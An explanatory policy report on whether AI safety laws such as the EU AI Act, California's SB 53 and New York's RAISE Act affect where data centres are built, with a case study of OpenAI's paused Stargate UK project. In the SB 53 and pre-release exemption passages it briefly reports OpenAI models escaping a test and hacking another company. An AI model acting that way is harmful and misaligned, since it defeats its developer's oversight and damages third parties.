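# Do AI safety rules influence where data centres get built?

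## How a data centre site is chosen and what AI safety rules require

Data centres are buildings full of computers, with the power supply and cooling to run them. Nearly all large AI systems run in them, and governments want the investment they bring. Many of these governments are also writing laws to limit the harm that AI models could do, and opponents warn that companies will respond by building elsewhere. Legislators who believe this warning have a reason to weaken or drop a safety law. If the warning is wrong, doing so reduces public protection without attracting a data centre.

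Fear of losing data centres to other countries influences policy on both sides of the Atlantic. Britain and France both made data centres central to their AI plans in early 2025. *The choice of locations for data centres and AI* (2025), by the consultancy Frontier Economics, concluded that countries with a passive approach risk missing out on them. The regulations it compared covered grid connections, energy, waste heat, data protection and financial incentives, but not AI models.

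The warning is federal policy in the United States, where the administration worries about the chilling effect of regulation and opposes state laws on advanced AI, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a study by the Washington think tank CSIS. The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 recommends limiting some AI funding for states whose AI rules might make the money less effective, and an executive order of December 2025 created a task force to challenge state AI laws. States continued to regulate AI anyway, the Associated Press reported in *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026). By October 2026 California, New York and Illinois had enacted laws on the most advanced models, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). A draft federal bill would override state laws on AI development for three years, GovTech reported in *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt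 States for 3 Years* (2026), but by mid-November Congress had passed no comprehensive AI law.

### What a data centre is

Data centres are usually measured by the electric power they can draw. One megawatt supplies roughly 1,000 American households. In *Compute at Scale*, Pilz and Heim (2023) put a typical new data centre at about 20 megawatts and its construction cost at $100 million to $200 million, excluding computers. They estimated that there were 10,000 to 30,000 data centres worldwide, of which perhaps 110 to 225 could draw more than 100 megawatts. The AI boom has made those figures outdated, and companies now plan single sites of a gigawatt (1,000 megawatts), about what a city of a million people uses.

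The company that owns a data centre is often not the one that develops the AI. In a colocation data centre, the owner supplies space, power and cooling, and other companies bring their own computers. Cloud operators such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft build very large data centres for their own services and rent out computing over the internet. An AI developer can therefore rent everything it needs without choosing a site.

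Data centres also differ in how close to their users they must be. Distance adds latency, the delay in sending data back and forth, and Frontier Economics cites automated trading and financial technology as uses that cannot tolerate much of it. Pilz and Heim found that most data centres are near major cities for this reason, though builders have put the largest ones in more remote places with enough land and power. Training, the process that builds an AI model, has no customer waiting for a reply, so it can take place very far from users. Inference, which runs the finished model for users, needs to be fast for some uses but not others. If AI rules push any data centres away, training sites should be the first to go, because they are the least tied to a location.

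### From shortlist to construction

The steps overlap and the order varies, but in the United States the choice of a site runs roughly as follows.

A company begins with a shortlist of regions. Frontier Economics groups the factors it considers into physical (power and telecoms infrastructure, available land), commercial (such as power prices) and regulatory (such as the rules for connecting to the grid). In a May 2026 client alert, the law firm Nixon Peabody tells developers to check for legislative risk at this stage too. It counted more than 300 data centre bills in over 30 states.

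The company then asks the local utility for a grid connection, meaning the right and the physical link to draw a given number of megawatts. Engineers study whether the lines and power stations can carry the new load. Nixon Peabody advises against committing serious money until the utility has issued a "will-serve" letter, its written commitment to supply the site. In crowded markets, the wait for a connection is about five to seven years. Because of this wait, known as the time to power, some developers install their own gas turbines, fuel cells or solar panels with batteries and start operating on those.

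Developers secure land while they seek a grid connection, because grid operators increasingly want proof that an applicant controls a site before it can join the queue. To avoid buying land that can't get power, developers use options, which give them the right to buy or lease a plot later. The contract can tie that step to milestones in the grid study. Nixon Peabody also recommends a clause that lets the buyer withdraw if the area adopts a moratorium, a temporary ban on new data centres or new grid connections.

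The developer then needs permits for zoning, noise, air quality and water, and a problem with any one of them can end the project. In Fort Meade, Florida, a development with local approval stopped because of limits on water permits.

Companies negotiate tax separately, and the terms can change while they are still choosing a site. Virginia's tax exemption for data centres is worth $1.6 billion, and in spring 2026 the state senate wanted to abolish it while the house wanted to attach environmental conditions. Indiana now makes companies share 1% of their tax savings with local governments.

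The main construction starts only then, and it depends on specialised equipment such as transformers, cooling systems and backup generators. Pilz and Heim already saw bottlenecks in the supply chain for this equipment in 2023. Some builders now order factory-made modules, which they can install within months and add in phases as power becomes available.

An AI safety rule here means a law that puts duties on those who develop or supply AI models because of the harm the models could do. Such a rule would most obviously affect the choice of site at the shortlist stage, because later steps depend on a particular utility, plot or county. The legislative risks in Nixon Peabody's alert are moratoria, power charges, water, noise and tax, and include no state law on AI models. This is only weak evidence that AI safety rules have little influence on siting, since an energy and property practice would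 be likely to write about those subjects anyway.

### Four kinds of rule

People use "AI regulation" for rules that ask very different things of different companies. It helps to sort them by what they bear on.

Strictly speaking, AI safety rules are the rules on models. California's SB 53, for example, has been in force since January 2026 and requires the largest developers to publish a document on how they manage catastrophic risk, and to follow it.

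Rules on buildings govern whether, where and how a company may build or connect a data centre. Virginia's HB 153 requires a special permit for sites of 100 megawatts or more, and the developer must carry out a noise study before the zoning decision. The rule applies whether the data centre trains AI models or stores photographs.

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's privacy law, lets a company store Europeans' personal data outside the European Economic Area only if it meets certain conditions. A company that does not meet them must use a data centre there.

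Export rules limit who can obtain advanced AI chips. Since October 2022 the United States has required exporters to get a licence before they ship the most advanced ones to China, though it has changed the terms several times. A company that wants to equip a data centre in a restricted country has to get chips under a licence or use weaker ones.

A rule's name does not reliably show whether it governs buildings, models or chips. The Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act, a bill that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced in March 2026, would halt construction of AI data centres until the government had studied their effect on the grid. It would regulate buildings and place no requirements on models. California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, was a bill on models, but it would also have required operators of computing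 clusters to know their customers. CSIS reports that in June 2026 the federal government used an export control, a tool usually applied to chips, to bar non-US citizens from two AI models made by Anthropic.

### What the AI safety laws require

The four laws most relevant to this question are the EU's AI Act, California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and South Korea's AI Basic Act. All of them identify powerful models partly by the number of arithmetic operations used to train them. This number is a rough measure of capability, but a developer can estimate it before training begins.

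The EU has the lowest thresholds. Its rules cover general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks, from about 10^23 operations. According to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*, providers must draw up technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. From 10^25 operations, or if the EU's AI Office designates a smaller model, the provider must also notify the Commission, evaluate the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it against cyberattack. A voluntary code of practice adds detail. For example, its signatories agree to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure within two days.

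These duties have applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents, obtain access to models for testing and order providers to correct faults, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026). Investment decisions made before August 2026 can therefore show how companies reacted to the prospect of enforcement, but not to enforcement itself. The EU has postponed a separate part of the act, on high-risk uses of AI, until December 2027 and in some cases August 2028, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

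California's SB 53, whose text appears in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's upper threshold, and reserves its heaviest duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. CSIS cites estimates from the research group Epoch AI that, as of May 2026, three notable models had passed 10^26 operations and around fifteen more were between 10^25 and 10^26. By those estimates, the EU's full duties apply to about six times as many models as California's.

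The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable chance that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. The incident must come about in one of several ways, such as the model helping to make a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control. A large developer must publish its framework for managing that risk and, normally every three months, send the state a summary of the risks from its internal use of its models. Any developer over the compute threshold must publish a report with each new model. It must also tell the state about a critical safety incident within 15 days, or alert the authorities within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger.

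SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026 (Alston & Bird). In August, OpenAI asked the state to strengthen the law, which it had once opposed, after its own models escaped a test and hacked another company, according to Constantin (2026), *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*. The request is some evidence against the idea that developers are fleeing regulation, though supporting a law takes little effort and is weak evidence of where OpenAI will build. Developers also face legal risk in California beyond SB 53. The attorney general sued OpenAI over the same incident in November, under public nuisance and unfair competition law that is much older than SB 53 (Barmann, 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*).

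New York's RAISE Act began as a stricter bill, but the final version, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in March 2026, closely follows California's law. The law firm Davis Polk describes how the two differ. New York gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, while California gives them 15 days. New York also requires a large developer to file a disclosure statement before it develops, deploys or operates a frontier model in the state, renew the statement every two years, and pay a share of the regulator's running costs. Registration opened on 10 November 2026, and a week later the attorney general announced a unit to enforce the act, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois has gone further with a similar law that will require annual independent audits from 2028, which KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws* (2026) identifies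 as a first among the states.

South Korea's act covers more and is enforced more lightly. It took effect on 22 January 2026, and the privacy professionals' association IAPP summarises its duties as transparency for generative and high-impact AI, safety for frontier models, and governance for AI in sensitive fields. Under a draft notice described by the law firm Baker Botts, the safety duties generally apply from 10^26 operations, with further risk-based criteria. Developers must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life and manage incidents. Yoo (2025) reported in *South Korea sticks with draft AI-law decree, pledges flexible management* that the government refused calls to suspend the duties. However, it is deferring most investigations and fines for at least a year, except in cases of serious social harm, according to the US International Trade Administration. In *South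 Korea sets the global standard for frontier AI regulation*, Digital Watch expects regulators to order corrections before they fine anyone, even after the deferral ends.

| Law | Compute line for the safety duties | Largest fine | Enforcement in December 2026 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 operations, or designation | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | Possible since 2 August 2026 | CSIS; Wilson Sonsini |
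| California SB 53 | Above 10^26 operations | $1 million per violation | Possible since 1 January 2026 | Alston & Bird; Davis Polk |
| New York RAISE Act | Above 10^26 operations | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Begins 1 January 2027 | Davis Polk |
| South Korea AI Basic Act | 10^26 operations, plus risk criteria | 30 million won, roughly $20,000 | Mostly deferred for at least a year | Digital Watch; International Trade Administration |

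These laws mostly require documents, tests and reports. The requirement most relevant to the building itself is security. CSIS found that nearly all such frameworks require physical or digital protection for a model's weights, the numbers that training produces and that a thief would need to copy the model. None of the four laws limits a data centre's use of power, water or land.

There are three views on whether AI safety rules affect where data centres get built. The first is that they drive data centres away, because companies see a new law as a cost and a sign that more laws will follow. The second is that they barely matter, because a developer that sells in a regulated market has the same duties wherever its computers are, and because access to power has more influence on the choice of site. The third is that the effect depends on the kind of rule. For example, a moratorium or a chip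 licensing requirement can move a project that would stay in place if the developer only had to publish a safety framework.

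## The case that AI regulation drives data centres away

People who warn that AI rules will drive companies away often don't distinguish between losing researchers, head offices, products and data centres. Some of the best-known warnings have little to do with data centres.

### Who makes the argument

The most prominent fight was over California's SB 1047 in 2024. If a model cost more than $100 million to train, the bill would have required its developer to guard against catastrophic harm and to be able to shut the model down. That August, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, wrote to the bill's author, state senator Scott Wiener, that it would lead engineers and entrepreneurs to leave California "in search of greater opportunity elsewhere". Eight of the state's Democratic members of Congress told the governor that companies might incorporate in other places or decline to release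 their models in California. These warnings were about staff, incorporation and products, so they would matter for where data centres get built only if the data centres moved too.

The Trump administration applies the argument to the country as a whole. "AI is far too important to smother in bureaucracy at this early stage," the White House wrote in its Action Plan. In his executive order of December 2025, President Trump complained that companies faced fifty different sets of state rules, which he said was especially hard on start-ups. He also objected that some states regulate beyond their own borders. That objection conflicts with the idea that companies can escape a state's rules by moving, because a Californian law that bound developers in Texas would still apply to a company that put its computers there.

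In Europe the usual reference is *The future of European competitiveness* (2024), which Mario Draghi, the former head of the European Central Bank, wrote for the European Commission. Draghi counted around 100 EU laws on technology and complained that some leading models already exceeded the computing threshold for the AI Act's extra duties. In July 2025 more than 40 European companies, including ASML, Airbus and the AI developer Mistral, asked the EU to postpone parts of the act for two years, saying this would reassure investors. But Draghi also found that European companies paid two to three times as much for electricity as American ones. His report is good evidence that Europe has trouble attracting investment, but it gives little indication of how much the AI Act contributes.

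### How a rule on models could move a building

Politicians and companies rarely explain how a rule on models would affect a decision about where to build. The most careful version of the argument draws on *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994) by Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck. A company that abandoned a data centre would lose most of what it spent on the shell, the substation and the cooling, and it needs many years of use to recover the money. If the law might change in that time, there is value in waiting to find out before building.

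Debating a strict AI law can delay data centre construction even if the law never passes. Suppose a data centre costs $1 billion to build. Over its life it will earn $1.4 billion in today's money if the law stays as it is, or $800 million if a strict law passes. The company thinks these outcomes are equally likely and expects to know within a year. If it builds now, its expected profit is $100 million. If it waits, it can drop the project if the strict law passes. That leaves an even chance of a $400 million profit a year from now, which is worth about $182 million today at a discount rate of 10%. Waiting is therefore worth about $80 million more than building now.

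The result depends on the strict law turning the project into a loss. If the law took only $20 million off the site's earnings, the company would build in either case, and waiting would just postpone its profit. The company must also be able to avoid the loss by building somewhere else. Waiting loses its advantage if a year's delay cuts the value of the later profit by half instead of by about a tenth, and an AI developer short of computing power may well think it does. Finally, chips make up most of the cost of an AI data centre, and their owner can move, sell or rent them out, so the company has less money tied to the location than the total price suggests.

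Companies might also withhold products from a country with strict rules, and that country would then need fewer computers to run them. Britain's Business Secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, made the first half of this argument in December 2026, when he told the BBC that a national AI law could cut Britain off from the newest models (Constantin, *Reynolds says UK AI law is 'not something any one country could pass'*, 2026). He also said it was "not as easy" as passing a law and watching the risks disappear (Corbett, *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away*, 2026).

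Companies have threatened to withhold services over regulation and have occasionally done so. In May 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company would stop operating in the EU if it could not comply with the AI Act, but two days later he said it had no plans to leave. In July 2024 Meta said it would not release in the EU a Llama model that handles images, and blamed an unpredictable regulatory environment. Meta was then in a dispute with privacy regulators over training on users' posts, so the GDPR is a more likely cause than the AI Act.

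Even where a company withholds a product, the effect on data centres is probably small. Only those that serve local users lose demand, and only for that company's newest models. A cloud operator with a data centre in Dublin or Frankfurt still has other customers.

A weaker argument is that companies want their computers near their staff, so if researchers left California, computing would leave with them. Data centres need people on site to install and repair hardware, but researchers start training runs over a network. OpenAI has its headquarters in San Francisco and its best-known data centre in Abilene, Texas, more than 1,000 miles away. A law that upset its San Francisco staff would have had no obvious effect on the Abilene site.

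A modest law might still worry investors if they think stricter rules will follow. Once a legislature has written definitions and set up an office to enforce the law, it can add a duty with just an amendment. Illinois gives this concern some support, since it added compulsory audits to a law much like California's. But New York cut its bill back until it resembled California's, and the EU has postponed its rules on high-risk uses. An investor who expected steady tightening after the AI Act passed in 2024 would have been wrong about at least the timing.

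### The threats to leave California

Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024, so it is unknown whether companies would have left California over it. He said the bill singled out the largest and most expensive models regardless of whether anyone used them in high-risk settings. Wiener had already responded to the threat that companies would leave, saying that the technology industry had also predicted an exodus over California's privacy law, and that leaving would not help a company that still did business in the state.

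A year later Newsom signed SB 53, which left out the shutdown requirement and the duty on operators of computing clusters to check their customers. That duty was the part of SB 1047 that affected data centres most directly, because it fell on whoever ran the machines. Companies have put up with SB 53, but that is little evidence of how they would have reacted to the earlier bill.

OpenAI considered leaving California, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report of September 2025, but because of resistance to its plan to become a more conventional company. OpenAI said it had no plans to go. In October, a month after Newsom signed SB 53, Attorney General Rob Bonta announced that OpenAI had committed to staying in the state. The company needed Bonta not to block its restructuring, so its commitment doesn't show that it preferred to stay. But the promise does suggest that the threat to leave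 was a bargaining position that OpenAI could easily give up.

### What OpenAI planned in Britain

People most often cite Stargate UK, a British data centre project that OpenAI announced in September 2025, during a state visit by President Trump. Its partners were the chipmaker Nvidia and Nscale, a young British company that builds AI data centres. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate UK* (2025), the company would "explore" taking up to 8,000 GPUs, the chips that do most of the arithmetic in AI, in the first quarter of 2026, and might take 31,000 over time. Each chip draws roughly two kilowatts with cooling, so the plan came to about 16 megawatts at first and 60 later.

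OpenAI named one site, Cobalt Park near Newcastle, in one of the AI Growth Zones that the government had chosen for data centre development. It said the chips would let it run its models on British soil for public services, banks and national security work, "where jurisdiction matters", but did not mention training.

On 9 April 2026 OpenAI put Stargate UK on hold. It said the project would go ahead "when the right conditions such as regulation and the cost of energy" allowed long-term investment (Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Pauses Stargate UK Data Center Citing Energy Costs*, 2026). Ben Spencer, the Conservative shadow science minister, said that when global companies give such reasons for walking away, "it tells you everything about the direction of travel" (Computing's *UK AI ambitions hit as OpenAI pauses major Stargate investment*).

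### Which regulation, and how much it mattered

OpenAI did not say which regulation it meant, as TechRadar's *OpenAI halts £31 billion Stargate UK project over rising energy costs* noted. Britain had no AI safety statute, so OpenAI cannot have meant one. Seven months after the pause, the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) still found no legislative framework for the safety of the most advanced AI. Developers give the government's AI Security Institute access to their models voluntarily.

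There was little sign that spring of a future law that OpenAI might have feared. In Computer Weekly's *OpenAI 'pauses' Stargate UK*, the Conservative peer Chris Holmes expected the government to leave an AI bill out of its May legislative programme. He regretted this because he thought a bill would bring clarity and so help the construction of data centres. The investment example gives his view some support, since a company waiting to learn what the law will be can stop waiting once Parliament has passed one, provided the law is bearable.

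Most commentators took "regulation" to mean copyright. The British government had wanted to let developers train models on copyrighted work unless the owner opted out. Musicians and publishers fought the plan, and in late March 2026, about two weeks before OpenAI's announcement, ministers retreated to an interim position. The Next Web's *OpenAI pauses Stargate UK* (2026) describes Britain's unsettled law as a material business risk, since computers in the country could expose OpenAI to British claims. That would be a serious worry for a training site, because copyright rules can depend on where training happens, but it is less clear why it would stop OpenAI from running finished models for British banks and hospitals. Amanda Brock, who heads the open technology body OpenUK, told Computing that copyright might be the real reason or "a convenient excuse".

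Energy is a more obvious obstacle. The Next Web put British industrial electricity prices at more than four times American ones. Requests for grid connections had risen from 41 gigawatts in November 2024 to 125 gigawatts by June 2025, with data centres accounting for an estimated 75 gigawatts. A developer could build a data centre in 18 to 24 months and then wait three to eight years for power. Most of this was already true when OpenAI announced the project, so it does not by itself explain why the company changed its mind. But by the time OpenAI paused it, the war with Iran was pushing energy prices up further, as The National's *OpenAI puts UK Stargate project on hold over energy costs* described.

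OpenAI was also preparing to sell shares to the public, and Bloomberg Law described the pause as part of an effort to rein in ambitious spending plans. Bill McCluggage, a former deputy head of government IT, told Computer Weekly that a company about to list would take fewer risks, and that the pause might also be a way to press ministers for support. He also mentioned reports of delays and disagreements in similar American projects, which British regulation cannot explain. But The Next Web described the American Stargate project as on track and the British pause as a geographic exception, so something specific to Britain or to this project probably contributed too.

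The Liberal Democrat peer Lord Clement-Jones called the regulatory explanation "laughable", because the rest of Europe had similar copyright problems and more regulation. His comparison is fair on AI law, but British indecision could still have bothered OpenAI more than a settled rule would have. Copyright policy, energy prices and OpenAI's spending all changed within a few weeks of each other, so the timing cannot separate their effects.

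The paused project may not have amounted to much. At the time of the pause, nobody had applied for planning permission for new data centre capacity at Cobalt Park, according to Computer Weekly. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI never visited its Stargate UK site, Guardian finds*, reported from a *Guardian* investigation that OpenAI had apparently never visited a key site before the announcement. An earlier investigation had found a scaffolding yard where a planned supercomputer should have been.

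The reported sums were also uncertain. TechRadar's headline valued Stargate UK at £31 billion, but OpenAI never disclosed a figure. The government said the growth zone could attract up to £20 billion. *Zoned by the Applicants* (EuropeanPowell, 2026) reports that officials, replying to a freedom of information request, described that number as an estimate of the investment needed to use the site's electricity supply. The blog post's author advises the campaign group that made the request. A further £10 billion, from the investment firm Blackstone for a site at Blyth, was separate from Stargate UK, according to the North East Combined Authority's *North East England set for billions in investment and thousands of jobs*. No one had promised these billions to Stargate UK, so they don't show how much investment regulation drove away.

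The pause is evidence only that a leading AI company was willing to publicly name regulation as one reason to hold back a data centre. OpenAI did not say how much regulation mattered compared with energy. It also did not say that the chips would go to another country instead, so the pause cannot count as a relocation. It cannot count as evidence against safety statutes either, because no such statute was involved.

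### After the pause

By October 2026 the news agency AFP was describing OpenAI's pause as a withdrawal, in a report on a second loss that BNN Bloomberg published as *Microsoft pulled out of AI data centre deal with a U.K. startup* (2026). Microsoft had agreed to lease computing at a data centre that Nscale planned in Loughton, north-east of London, but confirmed on 19 October that it would not. British media reported that grid officials had told Nscale the site would have no power until the 2030s. Nscale blamed a "London-wide grid issue" and began looking for other sources of power. Microsoft said only that the decision concerned a single site, and it kept its other contracts with Nscale.

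In the same month, the government tabled a clause that would let it inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems, according to Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*. Microsoft reportedly left because of a shortage of grid capacity, which would have stopped the project whatever the AI law, although the dates alone could make its exit look like a reaction to the clause. Ministers did not slow construction in response to either loss. In November the growth minister said data centres would continue as "essential infrastructure" (Chen (2026), in *UK has no plans to slow down AI data center construction*).

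Apart from OpenAI's statement about Stargate UK, which is only loosely an example, no owner of a prominent project seems to have publicly blamed an AI rule for a cancellation or a move. Some deterrence could go unseen, because companies seldom announce the places they strike off a shortlist, and that is the stage when an AI rule would be most likely to matter. But the companies and trade bodies that lobbied against SB 1047 and the AI Act had a strong reason to publicise any lost data centre they could point to, so their silence is modest evidence that such losses are rare.

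## The case that AI rules follow the customer and not the building

Companies may have so few examples of data centres lost to AI safety rules because moving one would not free them from those rules. A factory that moves abroad escapes its old country's labour and pollution laws, because those laws apply to what happens on the site. AI safety rules mostly apply to developers because of where they sell a model or how much computing they used to train it. A developer that moves its computers from Frankfurt to Texas and keeps selling to Germans owes the EU the same documents, tests and reports as before.

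### What the laws attach to

The first paragraph of the EU AI Act's *Article 2* gives duties to anyone who places a general-purpose model on the EU market, "irrespective of whether those providers are established or located within the Union". It does not mention where the computers are. A provider is whoever develops a model, or has one developed, and supplies it under its own name, even free of charge. Recital 97, one of the explanatory paragraphs at the front of the act, counts access over the internet as a form of supply, so a model can be on the EU market without any copy of it being in Europe. The European Commission reads the clause the same way in its guidance, and legislators left the wording unchanged when they amended the act in 2026.

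The act also covers AI systems, which are products built on models, such as chatbots or tools for screening job applicants. A business that uses such a system has duties if it is in the EU. A business or provider outside the EU also has duties if someone uses the system's output in the EU. For example, the act would apply to an American recruiter that uses an AI system on a server in Ohio to rank candidates for a Spanish client.

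*The EU AI Act's extra-territorial scope* (2024), an article in the journal *Data Protection Ireland*, finds that the Act's clause on AI output used in the EU is much broader than the GDPR, which reaches foreign companies only if they offer goods or services to people in the EU or monitor them. The article also notes that the recital refers to output "intended to be used" in the EU, while the binding text of Article 2 requires only that the output is used there. Read literally, Article 2 could cover a company whose customer forwarded an AI-generated report to Paris. However, the output clause applies only to AI systems. The safety duties on the largest general-purpose models depend on supply to the EU market.

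California's SB 53 has no territorial clause. It applies to developers that "trained or initiated the training" of a model above the computing threshold, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* explains, and its definition does not require the training, the staff or the customers to be in California. Some duties begin later, such as the report due when a developer deploys a new or substantially modified model, according to Goodwin's *California moves to regulate frontier AI with a focus on catastrophic risk* (2025). By contrast, an older Californian law on training data applies only if the developer makes its system available to Californians, according to the summary of SB 53 published by CalMatters.

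The limits on SB 53 come from the US constitution. California's courts can hear a case against a company only if it has some connection with the state, and the dormant Commerce Clause doctrine stops states from burdening interstate trade too heavily. The Supreme Court read that doctrine narrowly in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), when it let California ban the sale of pork from tightly confined pigs even though farmers in other states raised nearly all of them. The ruling should help California defend duties on models that companies sell there, but it helps less with SB 53's duties on models that a developer uses only internally, perhaps in another state, because nothing is on sale in California.

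New York's RAISE Act covers only models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* suggests that this limit could protect the act from a Commerce Clause challenge.

New York is also the one place on this list where a server might trigger a safety duty. A model that runs in a data centre in Buffalo arguably operates in New York even if no New Yorker uses it, and its developer could change that by running the model in Ohio instead. But to avoid the act, the developer would also have to keep the model from New York customers and develop it entirely outside the state. Few companies that sell to the American public would do that to avoid some paperwork.

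South Korea's AI Basic Act has the widest wording, with Article 4 covering acts abroad that affect the Korean market or users in Korea. Large foreign companies with no Korean address must appoint a local agent. The thresholds include annual revenue of 1 trillion won (around $700 million) and an average of a million daily Korean users.

The British government's proposal of October 2026 reaches foreign developers by a different route. Howse (2026), in *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill*, reported in September that ministers were considering powers to restrict access to AI systems that threaten national security. On 12 October the government announced that it would look at strengthening its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill to protect hospitals and utilities from AI that escapes human control (Cabinet Office, *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks*, 2026).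 The clause on inspecting and testing AI companies followed within days, with sanctions for those that refuse. Smith explains that the bill could cover a developer as a critical supplier because an energy company or a data centre in Britain uses its model.

The same bill would also make data centres above a certain size essential services with a duty to secure their networks, a minister told the House of Lords in a debate published by Westminster Brief. A company that built in Norway instead of Kent would avoid that duty, but it could still face the clause on developers if British power stations used its model.

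| Law or proposal | Who has duties | What triggers them | Does the computer's location matter? | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Providers in any country | Supplying the model in the EU | No | EU AI Act |
| EU AI Act, AI systems | Providers, and businesses that use the systems | Supply or use in the EU, or use of the output there | No | EU AI Act |
| California SB 53 | Developers of models above 10^26 operations | Training the model; for some duties, releasing it | No | Future of Privacy Forum; Goodwin |
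| New York RAISE Act | Developers of models above 10^26 operations | Developing, deploying or operating the model partly in New York | Possibly, if the computer is in New York | Morrison Foerster |
| South Korea AI Basic Act | AI businesses in any country | An effect on the Korean market or Korean users | No | Article 4 of the act |
| British clause, October 2026 | Developers in any country | For example, use of the model by an essential service | No for developers; yes for data centre owners, under the rest of the bill | Smith; Westminster Brief |

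### Trained in Texas, run from Norway, sold in Germany

Suppose a developer with its head office in San Francisco trains a model in Texas, using 2 × 10^26 operations. The developer runs the model on rented servers in Norway, where hydropower is plentiful, and sells access over the internet to companies in Germany.

Selling the model in Germany puts it on the EU market, and the model is large enough for the EU's full duties to apply. Under Article 54, the developer must also appoint a representative in the EU before the model goes on sale there, because the developer is based outside the EU.

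Using servers in Norway does not add to the developer's duties. Norway is outside the EU but belongs to the European Economic Area, which adopts much EU law and is meant to adopt the AI Act. The developer's duties would be the same if Norway never adopted the Act. The Norwegian company that owns the building and rents out the racks is not a provider of the model and has none of these duties.

Training a model in Texas with 2 × 10^26 operations does not avoid California's SB 53, because the run is above the law's threshold and the text has no exception for computers in other states. Texas also has its own AI law, in force since January 2026, which covers anyone who develops an AI system in the state. It mostly bans systems built with harmful intent, so it gives ordinary developers little reason to avoid Texas.

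Moving the servers from Norway to Iceland or Frankfurt would not change any of the developer's safety duties. Training the next model in Abu Dhabi would not change them either, though the developer might then need an American licence for the chips. If it dropped its German customers but kept its French ones, the AI Act would still apply, because the relevant market is the whole EU. It would have to leave the market in all 27 countries to shed the European duties, and it would still have the Californian ones.

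Rules that follow the customer therefore push a reluctant company to withhold or delay its product. Smith cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that developers delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in Britain and 11% in the EU, compared with the United States. Britain had no AI safety statute, so safety statutes cannot be the main cause of the delays there. The EU figure is only four percentage points higher, and although the AI Act may explain some of that gap, so may the GDPR and the EU's competition rules. Whatever the cause, customers wait for the product or go without it, wherever the data centre is.

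### Before a model goes on sale

The argument is weakest for a model that has no customers yet. Article 2 of the EU AI Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, as well as models built and used solely for scientific research. A company could train a very powerful model in Texas, let its own engineers use it for a year and have no obligations under the Act for it, if it never meant to sell the model in the EU.

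This gap in the law's reach gives the company no reason to prefer Texas, because a laboratory in Paris gets the same exemption for its research. Where European law might reach internal use, the staff's location seems to matter more than the server's, because the act covers AI systems that a provider puts into service "for own use in the Union". A company whose Munich office relied on an in-house system could have duties under the act even if the system ran in Norway.

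The exemption's limits are also unclear. It does not cover testing in real-world conditions, which the act defines as planned trials of a system outside the laboratory. If an unreleased model broke out of a test and attacked another company, as OpenAI's models did in July, lawyers could dispute whether the exemption still applied. A provider also has to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass 10^25 operations, which may happen long before release. A company that plans to sell in Europe therefore can't ignore the act during training.

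SB 53 covers more of this period because training itself triggers it and its risk reports extend to internal use. Britain has nothing equivalent. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee listed the lack of controls on training, internal use and containment among ten gaps in the country's safeguards.

How Parliament filled that gap would affect where data centres get built. A model has no customers before release, so the rule would have to apply to the company or to the computers. If it applied to training runs in British data centres, a developer could avoid it by training in another country. Requiring a licence for training would raise the same problem.

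### Companies out of reach and companies within it

A company can have duties under a law and still ignore them. The same committee wrote in November that firms in the United States and China, "outwith the UK's jurisdictional reach", develop most of the leading models. That is hard to reconcile with the government's clause from the previous month, unless "reach" means the power to collect a fine as well as impose one.

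European privacy regulators ran into this problem with Clearview AI, an American company that built a facial recognition database from photographs on the internet. The French, Italian and Greek authorities each fined it €20 million in 2022, and the Dutch authority fined it €30.5 million in 2024. Clearview has no office in the EU and disputed that the GDPR applied to it. The Dutch regulator began looking into whether it could hold the company's directors personally liable.

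A building does make some difference to enforcement, because a court could seize a data centre that a developer owns in Germany. This hardly matters for the largest developers, which already have European offices, bank accounts and customers who owe them money. The Commission can also order them to withdraw a model from the EU market, which would hurt any company that wants European revenue. That threat means little to a developer that publishes its model for anyone to download and earns nothing in Europe. The committee noted that Chinese developers increasingly release such open-weight models, which are hard to control afterwards. A developer with no European revenue can defy European law from its existing offices, so it has no need to move a data centre.

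A government has much more power over a company based in its territory. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic, the San Francisco company that makes the Claude models, to stop all foreign nationals from using its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Fortune (2026) reported that the order covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's non-citizen employees. Anthropic said it had to switch both models off for everyone. A US official confirmed that the department had sent the order, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

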